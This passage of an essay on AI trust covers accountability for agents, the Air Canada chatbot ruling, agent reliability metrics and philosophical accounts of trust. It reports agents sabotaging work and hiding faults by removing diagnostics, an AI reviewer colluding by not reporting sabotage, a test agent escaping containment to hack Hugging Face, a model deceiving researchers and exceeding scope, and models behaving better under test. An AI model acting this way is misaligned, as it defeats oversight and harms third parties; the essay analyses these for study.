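Agents raise a further difficulty because they take actions that an organisation would once have left to an employee. DeBardeleben (2026), who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that the arrangements that let organisations trust their employees do not transfer to agents. His main example is an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer.

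The agent can read the error logs, change the settings and rerun the simulation. If the run failed because of a real physical instability, the agent could loosen the tolerance for an acceptable result or remove the diagnostic that shows something is wrong. Either change might make the run finish, but it would hide the instability, which is what the scientists most need to know about.

A scientist might feel the same temptation, but knowing that colleagues could find out and that her career could suffer would affect her choice. The agent has no career or professional standing to lose. Its operators can retrain it, take away its tools or shut it down, but DeBardeleben regards these as engineering repairs. The sanctions fall instead on the people and organisations around the agent, a mismatch he calls accountability asymmetry.

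Better foresight would not remove the problem, because an agent may correctly predict that a looser tolerance will hide a fault and still choose it if its deployment rewards finishing the job. Engineers might one day build systems that care about their own future, but DeBardeleben doubts that this would be safer, since such a system might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority.

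Jones would not count a person who behaves well only from fear as fully trustworthy. DeBardeleben, by contrast, defines trust as a willingness to delegate under uncertainty once somebody has assessed and bounded the risk. For that purpose, an operator's fear may work as well as her conscience. This definition suits an employer, but a passenger might want her pilot to be motivated by more than fear.

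DeBardeleben himself raises an obvious reply. Nobody tries to punish an autopilot or a pacemaker. Society holds companies responsible for designing and using such devices, and it could treat AI the same way, by regulating the firm and making the deployer (the organisation that puts a system to use) pay for any harm.

DeBardeleben thinks this reply is partly right, and he does not want to shift blame from the deployer to the model. But he argues that liability only settles who pays after a failure, and something must also stop a bad action before it takes effect. The threat of a lawsuit can do that only if it has already led the company to put controls on the system. A program that summarises logs may need few controls, but an agent that can alter settings and submit jobs needs narrow permissions, a record that nobody can edit undetected, a way to undo its changes, and a reviewer other than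 itself.

DeBardeleben calls the separation of proposer and reviewer "engineered heterogeneity". One model might draft a change and another criticise it. Sensitive actions would need separate approval, and an auditor would later look for patterns such as steadily widening permissions. The reviewer has to differ enough from the proposer to notice what it missed. He cites simulated experiments by the AI developer Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. The AI judge reviewing its work shared the objection and declined to report the sabotage.

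This answer leaves the organisational view mostly intact. Aircraft makers also have to build their safeguards before take-off, and DeBardeleben accepts that the complaint that he is renaming ordinary operations safety has some merit. He also admits that the pressure on human operators is often weak, and he does not try to measure it, so the asymmetry may be smaller in practice than it sounds. The more important difference is probably that an agent, unlike an autopilot, does not have a narrow job, so a company can be fully liable for an agent and still not know which shortcut to block.

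### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The answer linked to another page of the same website, where the airline stated that it did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for a refund within a week. Air Canada refused. One of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

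The dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, Canada. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

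The case supports the organisational view well. The airline had sold the tickets, so it was responsible for the information its website gave Moffatt. Moffatt did not need to know how the chatbot worked, who had built it or how often it was right. Knowles and Richards had hoped for lawsuits like this one, in which members of the public help to establish what companies owe them.

The decision is narrower than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* observes that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The ruling also rests on negligence. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company that had taken such care might owe nothing for the same wrong answer. Nobody in the case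 raised the much harder question of how much care is reasonable for a system that can give a different answer each time.

Moffatt was also well placed to complain. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's written promise, and the airline's refusal made the loss obvious. Travellers who overpay because of a hidden commission have nothing to take to a tribunal, which is one reason Knowles and Richards want inspectors as well as courts.

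### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 the harm was much greater, and it was less clear who could demand an answer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to DeBardeleben, it had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation and made it less likely to refuse such requests, relying on a closed test environment to contain it. The system escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability. While looking for solutions to the test, it broke into the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, which no human had directed step by step.

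OpenAI expected the system to try to break into things, since that was the test. It did not foresee that its containment had a hole, or that a system aiming for a good score would keep breaking into things once it was outside. DeBardeleben therefore objects to headlines about a model that "went rogue". On the available evidence, the system never abandoned the objective OpenAI gave it. A better-behaved model might have stopped at the edge of the test, but he thinks it is more useful to ask how success on a test turned into real power over somebody else's computers.

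OpenAI was also slow to find out. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026). An organisation can hardly answer for its agents' actions while it does not know about them.

OpenAI accepted that its models were responsible and paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The following month Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, which Axios covered in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Neither is the kind of sanction Knowles and Richards have in mind. OpenAI chose to pause, and a Senate inquiry can embarrass a company but cannot fine it. By contrast, a bereaved passenger with a screenshot had earlier won a binding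 order for a few hundred dollars, because a tribunal with clear authority over the airline already existed.

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test either. It was subject to OpenAI's agents much as a job applicant is subject to a screening program. Hugging Face's customers could have studied OpenAI's products for years without learning anything about how OpenAI contained its experiments. People can learn little about a company's conduct from how well its products work, and in this case the conduct mattered more.

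### Whether developers are predictable

Trusting an organisation requires some basis for predicting what it will do. Airlines keep to limits on pilots' working hours, even when a competitor would gain by ignoring them, because a regulator sets and enforces the limits. AI developers, by contrast, have mostly written their own limits.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). One argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But Anthropic must have known about competition when it made the promise.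 A cloud provider that misses its contractual target owes its customers a credit, but the people Anthropic's promise was supposed to protect had no contract and received nothing when the company dropped it.

The company now keeps a public record of some changes of this kind. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists goals that the company has completed or significantly altered, with their original wording. In February, for example, it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that would match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. Readers can see what the company promised and when it changed a goal, but they still have to take its word for the result because Anthropic judged its own success.

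OpenAI surprised people in the other direction in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems much more gently in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), saying the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

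Holding back the model seems to be better evidence of trustworthiness than a written promise, because OpenAI gave up a product while competing fiercely with Anthropic. It suggests that somebody inside the company could act on a bad test result. But it was only one decision, and people can plan around a promise more easily. The public also heard about this model because the company held it back. If OpenAI had released an earlier model that did equally badly, outsiders might never have learned of the test.

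OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company had also paused training of its most capable systems and, according to Bloomberg, resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Customers have little way to tell whether the gap of less than two months means that OpenAI's engineers fixed the problem quickly or that the company set a low bar for the fix.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause was to last six weeks, until January, and the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* adds that the chief executive, Dario Amodei,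 denied any link to a particular incident, and that the company had moved dozens of employees to safety work, with more than 100 to follow.

Anthropic delayed the release of its next model in November, nine months after it gave up its promise to pause. The two decisions don't strictly conflict, since the promise covered development rather than release, and a company can always be more careful than its policy requires. But nobody could have predicted the delay from the February policy. The financial incentives are also hard to interpret. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. If investors reward caution, the public can expect more of it, at least until a competitor pulls ahead.

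Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the company, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term. But he says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes dictate its choices in ways that are not obvious to outsiders. Both could be right, and an outsider who believed both still could not predict what the company will do next time.

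Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He evidently takes the words in brackets seriously, because he goes on to propose principles for legislation. As long as developers are only willing, not required, people who want to know whether the next model will be safe have to judge the character and intentions of the people in charge, which airline passengers don't have to do.

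## The view that reliability is not enough for trustworthiness

Many philosophers think trust differs from reliance because it involves judgements about character and intentions. A woman who trusts her sister relies on her, but also believes, for instance, that her sister wishes her well or has made her a promise. Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". If that is right, a perfect record would show that an AI system was reliable, but not whether it deserved trust. Philosophers disagree about what the extra factor is. On some accounts only a creature with feelings could have it, while on others an airline or even a piece of software might.

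### Goodwill and commitment

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier argued that trusting people means depending on their goodwill, whereas relying on them may mean depending only on their habits, fears or interests. Her best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had overslept one morning, he might have disappointed them but would not have let them down, because he did not keep his routine for their sake.

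Philosophers often credit Annette Baier with the idea that failed trust is betrayal, while failed reliance is only disappointment. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that her claim was weaker: the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". This weaker claim fits ordinary life better, since a friend who forgets to water someone's plants has let that person down but hardly betrayed them.

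In another of Baier's examples, someone has poisoned food in a local shop. Customers who have no other shop must keep relying on it, but they can do so without trust, because fear of the new security guards may deter the poisoner and the shopkeeper's interest in his profits gives him a reason to take precautions. Customers may also trust the shopkeeper to want them unharmed, but Baier adds that this goodwill may last only as long as it doesn't conflict with his profits, and anyone who depends on goodwill is exposed to its limits.

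Goodwill is not sufficient either. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. He means well, but he is untrustworthy because he has taken on more than the parents entrusted to him. OpenAI gave a similar reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not stay within its authorised tasks.

Karen Jones developed the idea of goodwill in 1996. Purves and Davis adapted her later account of trustworthy people to courts and police. For Jones, trust is optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that the thought of being counted on will move that person to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that this optimism restricts what people will infer about each other's likely actions. If a friend is late, for example, someone who trusts him assumes that traffic delayed him.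 The same habit would be risky with a chatbot, because a user might explain away mistakes that should make her check its answers.

Jones limited trust to things that have wills, but she counted firms and government bodies among them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her as writing that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", and that people can merely rely on machinery. She may have had firms in mind when she wrote "artificial", but the word could also include a machine with a will, if anyone builds one.

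Katherine Hawley thought that commitment, rather than goodwill, distinguishes trust from mere reliance. In an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from her, a man regularly brings too much lunch to work because he is a bad judge of quantities, and a colleague eats what he leaves. The colleague relies on him for lunch but doesn't trust him to provide it, because he never committed to doing so. Suppose instead that the two enjoy eating together, and he tells her what he plans to bring the next day. If he turns up with nothing, she can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology.

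For Hawley, to trust someone to do something is to believe that he has a commitment to do it and to rely on him to meet it. To distrust him is to believe that he has the commitment but not to rely on him to meet it. This explains why nobody distrusts a shelf that holds books badly, since a shelf has no commitments. Motives are irrelevant on this account, because a person can keep his word out of affection, pride or fear of embarrassment. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, described a project on both trustworthiness and competence. On her later account, a trustworthy person avoids taking on commitments that she is not competent to meet. Many AI products would do badly by that standard, because they attempt almost anything a user asks for.

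An airline seems to meet Hawley's definition easily, because it commits to carrying a passenger when it sells her a ticket. Hawley herself was sceptical about extending trust to groups, and thought we might do just as well to talk about their reliability. But if trust requires commitment as well as reliability, an organisation has a much better claim to it than if the added requirement were affection.

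### Ryan's argument that nobody can trust AI

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The group wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself as well as the companies behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) responds that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it.

He begins with three conditions that philosophers of all schools include in trust. The person who trusts is confident that the other will do something, believes that the other is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it doesn't happen. AI can meet all three conditions. People may be nervous of driverless cars, but they were once nervous of trains, and engineers may solve a lack of competence. Passengers in a driverless car are vulnerable to it.

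Ryan thinks that trust also requires the possibility of betrayal, and he uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Herman Tavani to argue that AI cannot betray anyone. Tavani imagines owning a driverless car with a robot chauffeur, Johnny-Bot. He has to get his wife to hospital and orders Johnny-Bot to drive through a red light. The robot refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani would feel let down, but he concedes that it would be unfair to accuse Johnny-Bot of betraying him, since its software did not allow it to do anything else.

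The last requirement is the right kind of motive. On the affective account, which Ryan takes from Baier and Jones, the trusted party must act from goodwill. He argues that AI cannot do this because it feels nothing, and so nothing matters to it. On the normative account, the trusted party must do what it ought to do and be someone or something we can properly blame if it doesn't. Ryan argues that AI doesn't meet this standard either, because it is not morally responsible for its actions.

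A third account, the rational one, treats trust as a prediction from past behaviour, and AI easily meets it. But Ryan says that this account describes reliance rather than trust. He cites a case from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women who work for him well only because he fears legal sanctions. If the women know about his fear, they can predict that he will keep treating them well, but they would still not call him trustworthy. People also sometimes place trust where the record is poor, as when countries sign peace treaties with enemies who have broken their word before.

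Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reduce arguments of this kind to three steps:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or keeps to moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

On this view, AI is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, because the terms don't apply to it, just as colours don't apply to numbers. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who belonged to the European expert group, called the group's guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

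Ryan also has a practical worry that talk of trusting an AI system may make it easier for its makers to blame the system when it does harm. Some philosophers have argued that it would be unfair to hold designers responsible for machines that learn, because nobody has enough control over what such machines do. Ryan answers that any company selling a product is responsible for making sure it is safe, and that a carmaker could not excuse a fatal crash by pointing to the car's autonomy. He would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and reserve trust for the people and organisations that build and use it. An eBay user, for example, relies on the site's algorithms but trusts the company to protect her from fraud. The tribunal in the Air Canada case similarly held the airline responsible for its chatbot.

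Much of this conclusion follows from Ryan's definition of trust. Anyone who counts the rational account as a kind of trust can accept everything Ryan says about machines and disagree only about what the word "trust" covers. He also wrote in 2020 about "narrow" AI, built for limited tasks, and described its emotional responses as pre-defined and programmed. This description fits language models poorly, because their developers do not write out their replies. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of *In AI We Trust*, suggests that the answer to whether people can trust AI may be "not yet". But the main steps of Ryan's argument do not depend on how narrow the AI is, because a system can become far more capable without starting to feel anything or becoming a sensible target of blame.

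Viehoff (2023) raises a more troublesome objection in *Making Trust Safe for AI*. If people cannot trust AI, they cannot *distrust* it either. A job applicant who suspects that a screening program is rigged against her would have to call it unreliable, though her complaint may be that it rejects people like her very consistently. She could instead say that she distrusts the company that made it, which works well when she knows which company that is.

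### Trustworthiness without goodwill

The philosopher Onora O'Neill offers a test that is easier to apply. She suggests deciding whether to trust somebody in a particular matter by asking whether they are competent, honest and reliable. Institutions can show all three. A hospital can publish its surgeons' qualifications and results, and outsiders can check whether it reported its mistakes truthfully. The test doesn't require knowing whether the hospital cares about its patients. O'Neill does not think that evidence completely settles whether to trust someone. Ryan quotes her observation that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but need not agree about whether to trust him.

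She concedes much to the view that reliability is not enough, because her test also requires honesty. Honesty involves saying what one believes. A thermometer can be accurate but has no beliefs, and philosophers dispute whether a language model has any. The test therefore suits the company better than the system. The travel assistant with the secret hotel commission is competent at booking trips and reliable in 99% of cases, but its owner fails the honesty requirement.

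The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp reject the idea that trustworthiness requires human psychology. *Beyond the algorithm* explains that, on their account, being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and an artefact's obligations come from its functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions and others from a history of success. A knife has the function of cutting partly because earlier knives cut well, which benefited their owners and helps explain why people still make knives.

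The history behind a function matters because designers make mistakes. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-diagnosis program whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works as its designers planned, but such programs exist because they find tumours, so it is malfunctioning and is less trustworthy than one that finds them. When a program's designed function conflicts with its historical one, the historical one takes priority. Simion and Kelp also object to Hawley's emphasis on avoiding broken commitments, since a driverless car with no commitments to go anywhere would have none to break.

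Their account also gives a reason for the virtues listed in policy documents, which often require AI to be safe, fair and explainable without saying why. Loan applicants are owed an explanation of how a program scored them, because they need to know how to improve their chances. Patients may be owed much less explanation of a program's diagnosis, since few of them could follow it.

According to *Beyond the algorithm*, Simion and Kelp concede that goodwill strengthens trustworthiness, though they hold that it is not required. A doctor who cares about her patients could therefore be more trustworthy than an equally dependable program. They also give up part of the contrast that Baier and Ryan wanted to draw. A diagnostic program's obligations are mostly to find tumours, so its trustworthiness is close to reliability, measured against a standard that its designer cannot simply choose.

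It can also be unclear which successes give a system its function. Suppose travel assistants survive in the market because they earn commissions for their owners. Steering travellers to the wrong hotel would then help explain why these assistants continue to exist, and an assistant that did it well might seem to be fulfilling its obligations. Simion and Kelp could reply that only benefits to users count, or that travellers would abandon an assistant if they knew what it was doing. But then the account needs a view about whom the system ought to serve, which can't be derived from the history of the system's success.

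Other philosophers redefine trust rather than trustworthiness. Viehoff describes C. Thi Nguyen's proposal that to trust something is to rely on it without stopping to ask whether it will hold, as a climber may rely on her rope. By this definition, Kant's neighbours trusted him as soon as they stopped checking their clocks. The definition plausibly describes how people use satellite navigation, but it doesn't help anyone decide which systems deserve trust, because a climber can have the same unquestioning attitude towards a frayed rope. Zanotti and colleagues instead treat trust in AI and trust between people as two related notions, which concedes Ryan's point that trust in AI is not the kind that friends have.

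### Two advisers with the same record

However the dispute about words is settled, a record of reliability covers only the conditions that a person or system has met so far, and quite different causes can produce the same record. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* calls it "naïve" to trust a technology only because it has worked reliably over time, since this assumes that future events will be like past ones. The same problem arises when people trust each other. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years before a court convicted her of fraud. Her long career had looked like evidence of medical training, but she had no medical qualifications.

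Suppose two financial advisers, Anna and Ben, are equally competent. Anna charges by the hour and recommends whatever suits her client best, while Ben earns a commission and recommends whatever pays him most. For ten years the best fund happens to pay the highest commission, so each of them recommends it to all 200 of their clients, and the advice is sound every time.

Then a new fund opens. It holds the same shares but charges 0.2% a year instead of 1% and pays advisers nothing. Anna starts to recommend it, but Ben doesn't. If the shares grow by 5% a year before charges, a client who invests $100,000 for 20 years ends up with about $255,000 on Anna's advice and about $219,000 on Ben's. Ben's motive and skill have not changed, and he would have given the same advice earlier if the new fund had existed then.

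A longer record would not have helped. A client who doesn't know how her adviser earns his money might think it equally likely that he follows her interests or his commission. Evidence should change her mind only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. She would have received 200 sound recommendations under either explanation, so she should still put the chances at 50%, and 2,000 recommendations wouldn't change that. If she expects the best fund to stop paying him the highest commission in three out of ten future cases, she should expect sound advice in 85% of future cases (half of 100% plus half of 70%), even though all his past advice was sound.

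Real records are usually more informative than this. Over ten years, the best fund for the client and the one that paid the adviser most would probably differ now and then, and the client would learn more from one clear case of this than from all the other cases together. So the record needs to include such cases as well as be long. It also matters who chose the cases. An adviser who could tell which clients were inspectors might give them better advice than everybody else, and a model that recognises a test could similarly behave better during it.

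An AI system can have this problem even if nobody pays a commission. Suppose developers reward one language model during training for answers that users rate highly, and another for answers that are true. As long as users prefer true answers, the two models may behave identically. But they answer differently when a user asks whether her business plan is good and it isn't. The developers may not know which other questions the models would answer differently, because nobody wrote down a rule the models follow. Researchers have trained models to pursue hidden objectives to test whether auditors could detect those objectives.

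### What knowledge of motives adds

Someone who judges services by their record has a good answer to the case of Ben. An inspector can pose as a client whose best option is a fund that pays no commission and see what Ben recommends, just as a tester could expose the travel assistant's hidden commission. She doesn't need to ask how Ben feels about his clients. On this reasoning, a claim about someone's motive is a prediction about how they will behave in conditions that have not come up yet, and we can test it with a better record.

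But the inspector had to know which case to try, and she thought of a fund without a commission because she knew how advisers earn their money. Someone who knows what produces a person's behaviour can often predict it in conditions that no one has tested, and can also choose better tests. This is still prediction, but it requires more than the record of past behaviour. Knowing what produces behaviour matters more with AI agents, because the list of possible conditions is much longer.

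Baier thought that trust was about more than prediction, and wrote that trustworthiness is "not just mechanical dependability". In her lectures, published as *Trust* (1991), she considers a man who has given his bank a standing order to send a woman flowers on the same date each year. The woman can be nearly certain that the flowers will come, but if she claimed to trust him to remember her birthday, she would be speaking ironically.

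The flowers are a persuasive example because the woman wants him to remember, whereas a client wants her savings to grow. If the new fund had never opened, Ben's clients would have retired with as much money as Anna's, and it is hard to see what they would have lost. Some of them might mind how he chose their investments if they found out, and they could reasonably complain if he had claimed to put them first. But for services like his, the motive matters mostly because the fund might open. It may matter much more in a chatbot that people use for company.

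Baier's argument from discretion is better. She says that to trust people is to let them decide how best to advance one's welfare, and to wait before asking for an account. A client often needs an adviser because she cannot say in advance what good advice would be, so she cannot simply predict a list of actions. She can still make the more general prediction that the adviser's decisions will serve her interests. But only evidence about what guides those decisions could justify that prediction, and past decisions are incomplete evidence of what guides them. Users are in a similar position when they give an AI agent a goal and let it choose the steps.

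Motives also affect blame and apology. When Ben's client discovers the cheaper fund, she can accuse him of putting his income before her interests. She could not sensibly accuse a program of this, but she could accuse the company that set the program's goals. Under Purves and colleagues' model, she can assess that company by its procedures and incentives instead of its feelings.

For most uses of AI, then, the practical disagreement is about how well anyone can predict a system's behaviour in conditions it has not yet met, and with what kind of evidence. People who would judge AI by its record, people who look to the organisation behind it and people who think that reliability is not enough give different answers to five questions of fact:

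1. Do AI systems behave the same way each time they receive the same task, so that past results describe something stable?
2. How much testing would it take to show that serious failures are rare?
3. Does a system's behaviour under test predict its behaviour in use?
4. What can auditors establish about a system, and about the organisation behind it, that the organisation's own claims cannot?
5. Can people tell when an AI system is about to fail, in time to stop relying on it?

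## Whether AI systems behave the same way each time

Past results are a poor guide to future ones unless the system does roughly the same thing each time it gets the same task. Two airline passengers with the same kind of ticket and the same reason for a refund should get the same answer, and mostly do, but an AI agent may treat them differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that approves a refund on three attempts out of five and refuses it on the other two, although neither the request nor the policy has changed. The agent's average accuracy would not help the passengers it refused.

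Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents for four properties that engineers look for in aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars. Consistency means giving the same result when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. Robustness means maintaining performance when wording, tools or surroundings change in ways that should not matter. Predictability means whether an agent can identify when it is likely to fail, and safety means whether its failures do limited harm. They treat all four as separate from capability, because a very capable agent may be erratic and a weak one may fail in the same harmless way every time.

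### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose a company tries two agents on the same ten tasks. The first always solves the same eight and always fails the other two. The second solves each task 80% of the time. Both are 80% accurate on average, but the company can find out which two tasks the first agent fails and give them to an employee. The second agent could fail any task on any attempt.

Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with an outcome consistency score. For each task, they take the share of runs that succeed, p, and compute (2p − 1)², then average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when an agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task that an agent always or never solves scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0.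 The steady agent scores 1, and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

Two other measures show the same gap. Averaged over the ten tasks, the chance that an agent solves a task at least once in five attempts (pass@5) is 80% for the steady agent and more than 99.9% for the erratic one. The chance that it succeeds on all five attempts (pass^5) is 80% for the steady agent and about 33% (0.8^5) for the erratic one. A developer who reports the best of several attempts is therefore describing something quite different from what a customer gets in one attempt.

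Inconsistency has one advantage. If the erratic agent's mistakes are independent, its owner can run each task five times and keep the most common result, which raises the success rate to about 94%. Repetition does not help the steady agent. The method works only when wrong attempts are harmless, as they may be when an agent looks up a fact. It would not work for an airline's refunds, because each attempt could issue another refund.

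### How the Princeton team tested agents

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that are fairly easy for people but require an agent to browse the web, read files or combine several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. It succeeds only if the final database is correct. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

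Each agent was to attempt every task five times under the same conditions. The team then had another model write five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed details such as date formats and the order of fields in a database. After each task, the team asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded, on a scale from 0 to 100. A language model, GPT-4o, checked the records of the agents' actions for broken rules.

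These tests produce twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The ranges below come from the Princeton team's dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages each agent's scores over both benchmarks.

| Dimension | Measure | What it compares | Lowest and highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure on repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 |
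| Consistency | Types of action | How often each kind of action occurs | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | The sequence of steps | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and other resources used | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without failing tools | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with and without changed formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with original and reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
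| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence in successes and in failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Each statement of confidence and its outcome | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks with and without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | Severity of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

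Rabanser and colleagues offer their scores as a way to compare agents until someone works out a stricter definition. A score of 0.87 does not mean that an agent works 87% of the time. Unlike the pump, AI agents have no settled list of operating conditions, and the researchers add that people have not agreed on what counts as a failure. For example, an agent may reach the right answer by an unsafe route.

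### What changes from one run to the next

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' results varied between attempts even though they set every model that allowed it to always pick the most likely token. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this setting, so the team left them on their defaults. Even with the setting, rounding can cause results to vary. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A busy server groups different users' requests together, and the size of the group can affect the order of the calculations. Usually this makes no difference, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can affect which one is picked, and everything the agent does afterwards may differ. Agents working on GAIA also use the live web, which can change between attempts.

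OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved many more of the airline tasks than its predecessor, GPT-5.2, but was hardly any more consistent from run to run. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% accuracy and an outcome consistency score of 0.829. With five runs per task, that score corresponds to mixed results on roughly five to seven of the 26 tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% accuracy and a consistency score of 0.795, which corresponds to about one more task with mixed results.

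GPT-5.5 was much less consistent on GAIA's open-ended questions. Its overall consistency score, which also covers the agent's steps and costs, was 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. A company that tested it only on the airline tasks would overestimate how consistently it does web research.

Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Suppose an agent searches, reads and then calculates on one run, but searches, calculates and then reads on the next. The two runs score 1 for types of action because they contain the same actions, but only about 0.33 for order because two of the three steps are in different places. A customer may not care about the order as long as the answer is right, but an auditor might, because a company that has checked that one order is safe has not checked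 the others.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Low accuracy may also be part of the explanation, because an agent that fails a task every time counts as consistent. The least accurate of the 15 agents solved only 16.7% of tasks but had the fifth-highest score for outcome consistency (0.80). The formula also favours it slightly, because an agent with that accuracy cannot score below about 0.44 however erratic it is, whereas one that solves half its tasks can score 0. Outcome consistency is therefore most informative for comparing agents that are about equally accurate.

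The number of runs also affects the score. An agent with an even chance of solving every task should score 0, but over five runs it would score 0.2 on average, because four or five of the results would often match by chance. The published scores are therefore probably slightly too high for erratic agents. An earlier draft's scores were too low, because a mistake in its formula gave 0 to every task on which the runs did not all agree. The team corrected the mistake after four readers pointed it out.

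Not everybody wants consistency. Someone who asks for birthday party ideas would rather not get the same five every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest leaving out whichever measures conflict with the system's purpose.

### Sensitivity to wording

Most agents coped well with broken tools, often by trying again, and with rearranged data. They coped less well when someone reworded a request. For instance, a user might reasonably expect "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" to produce the same result.

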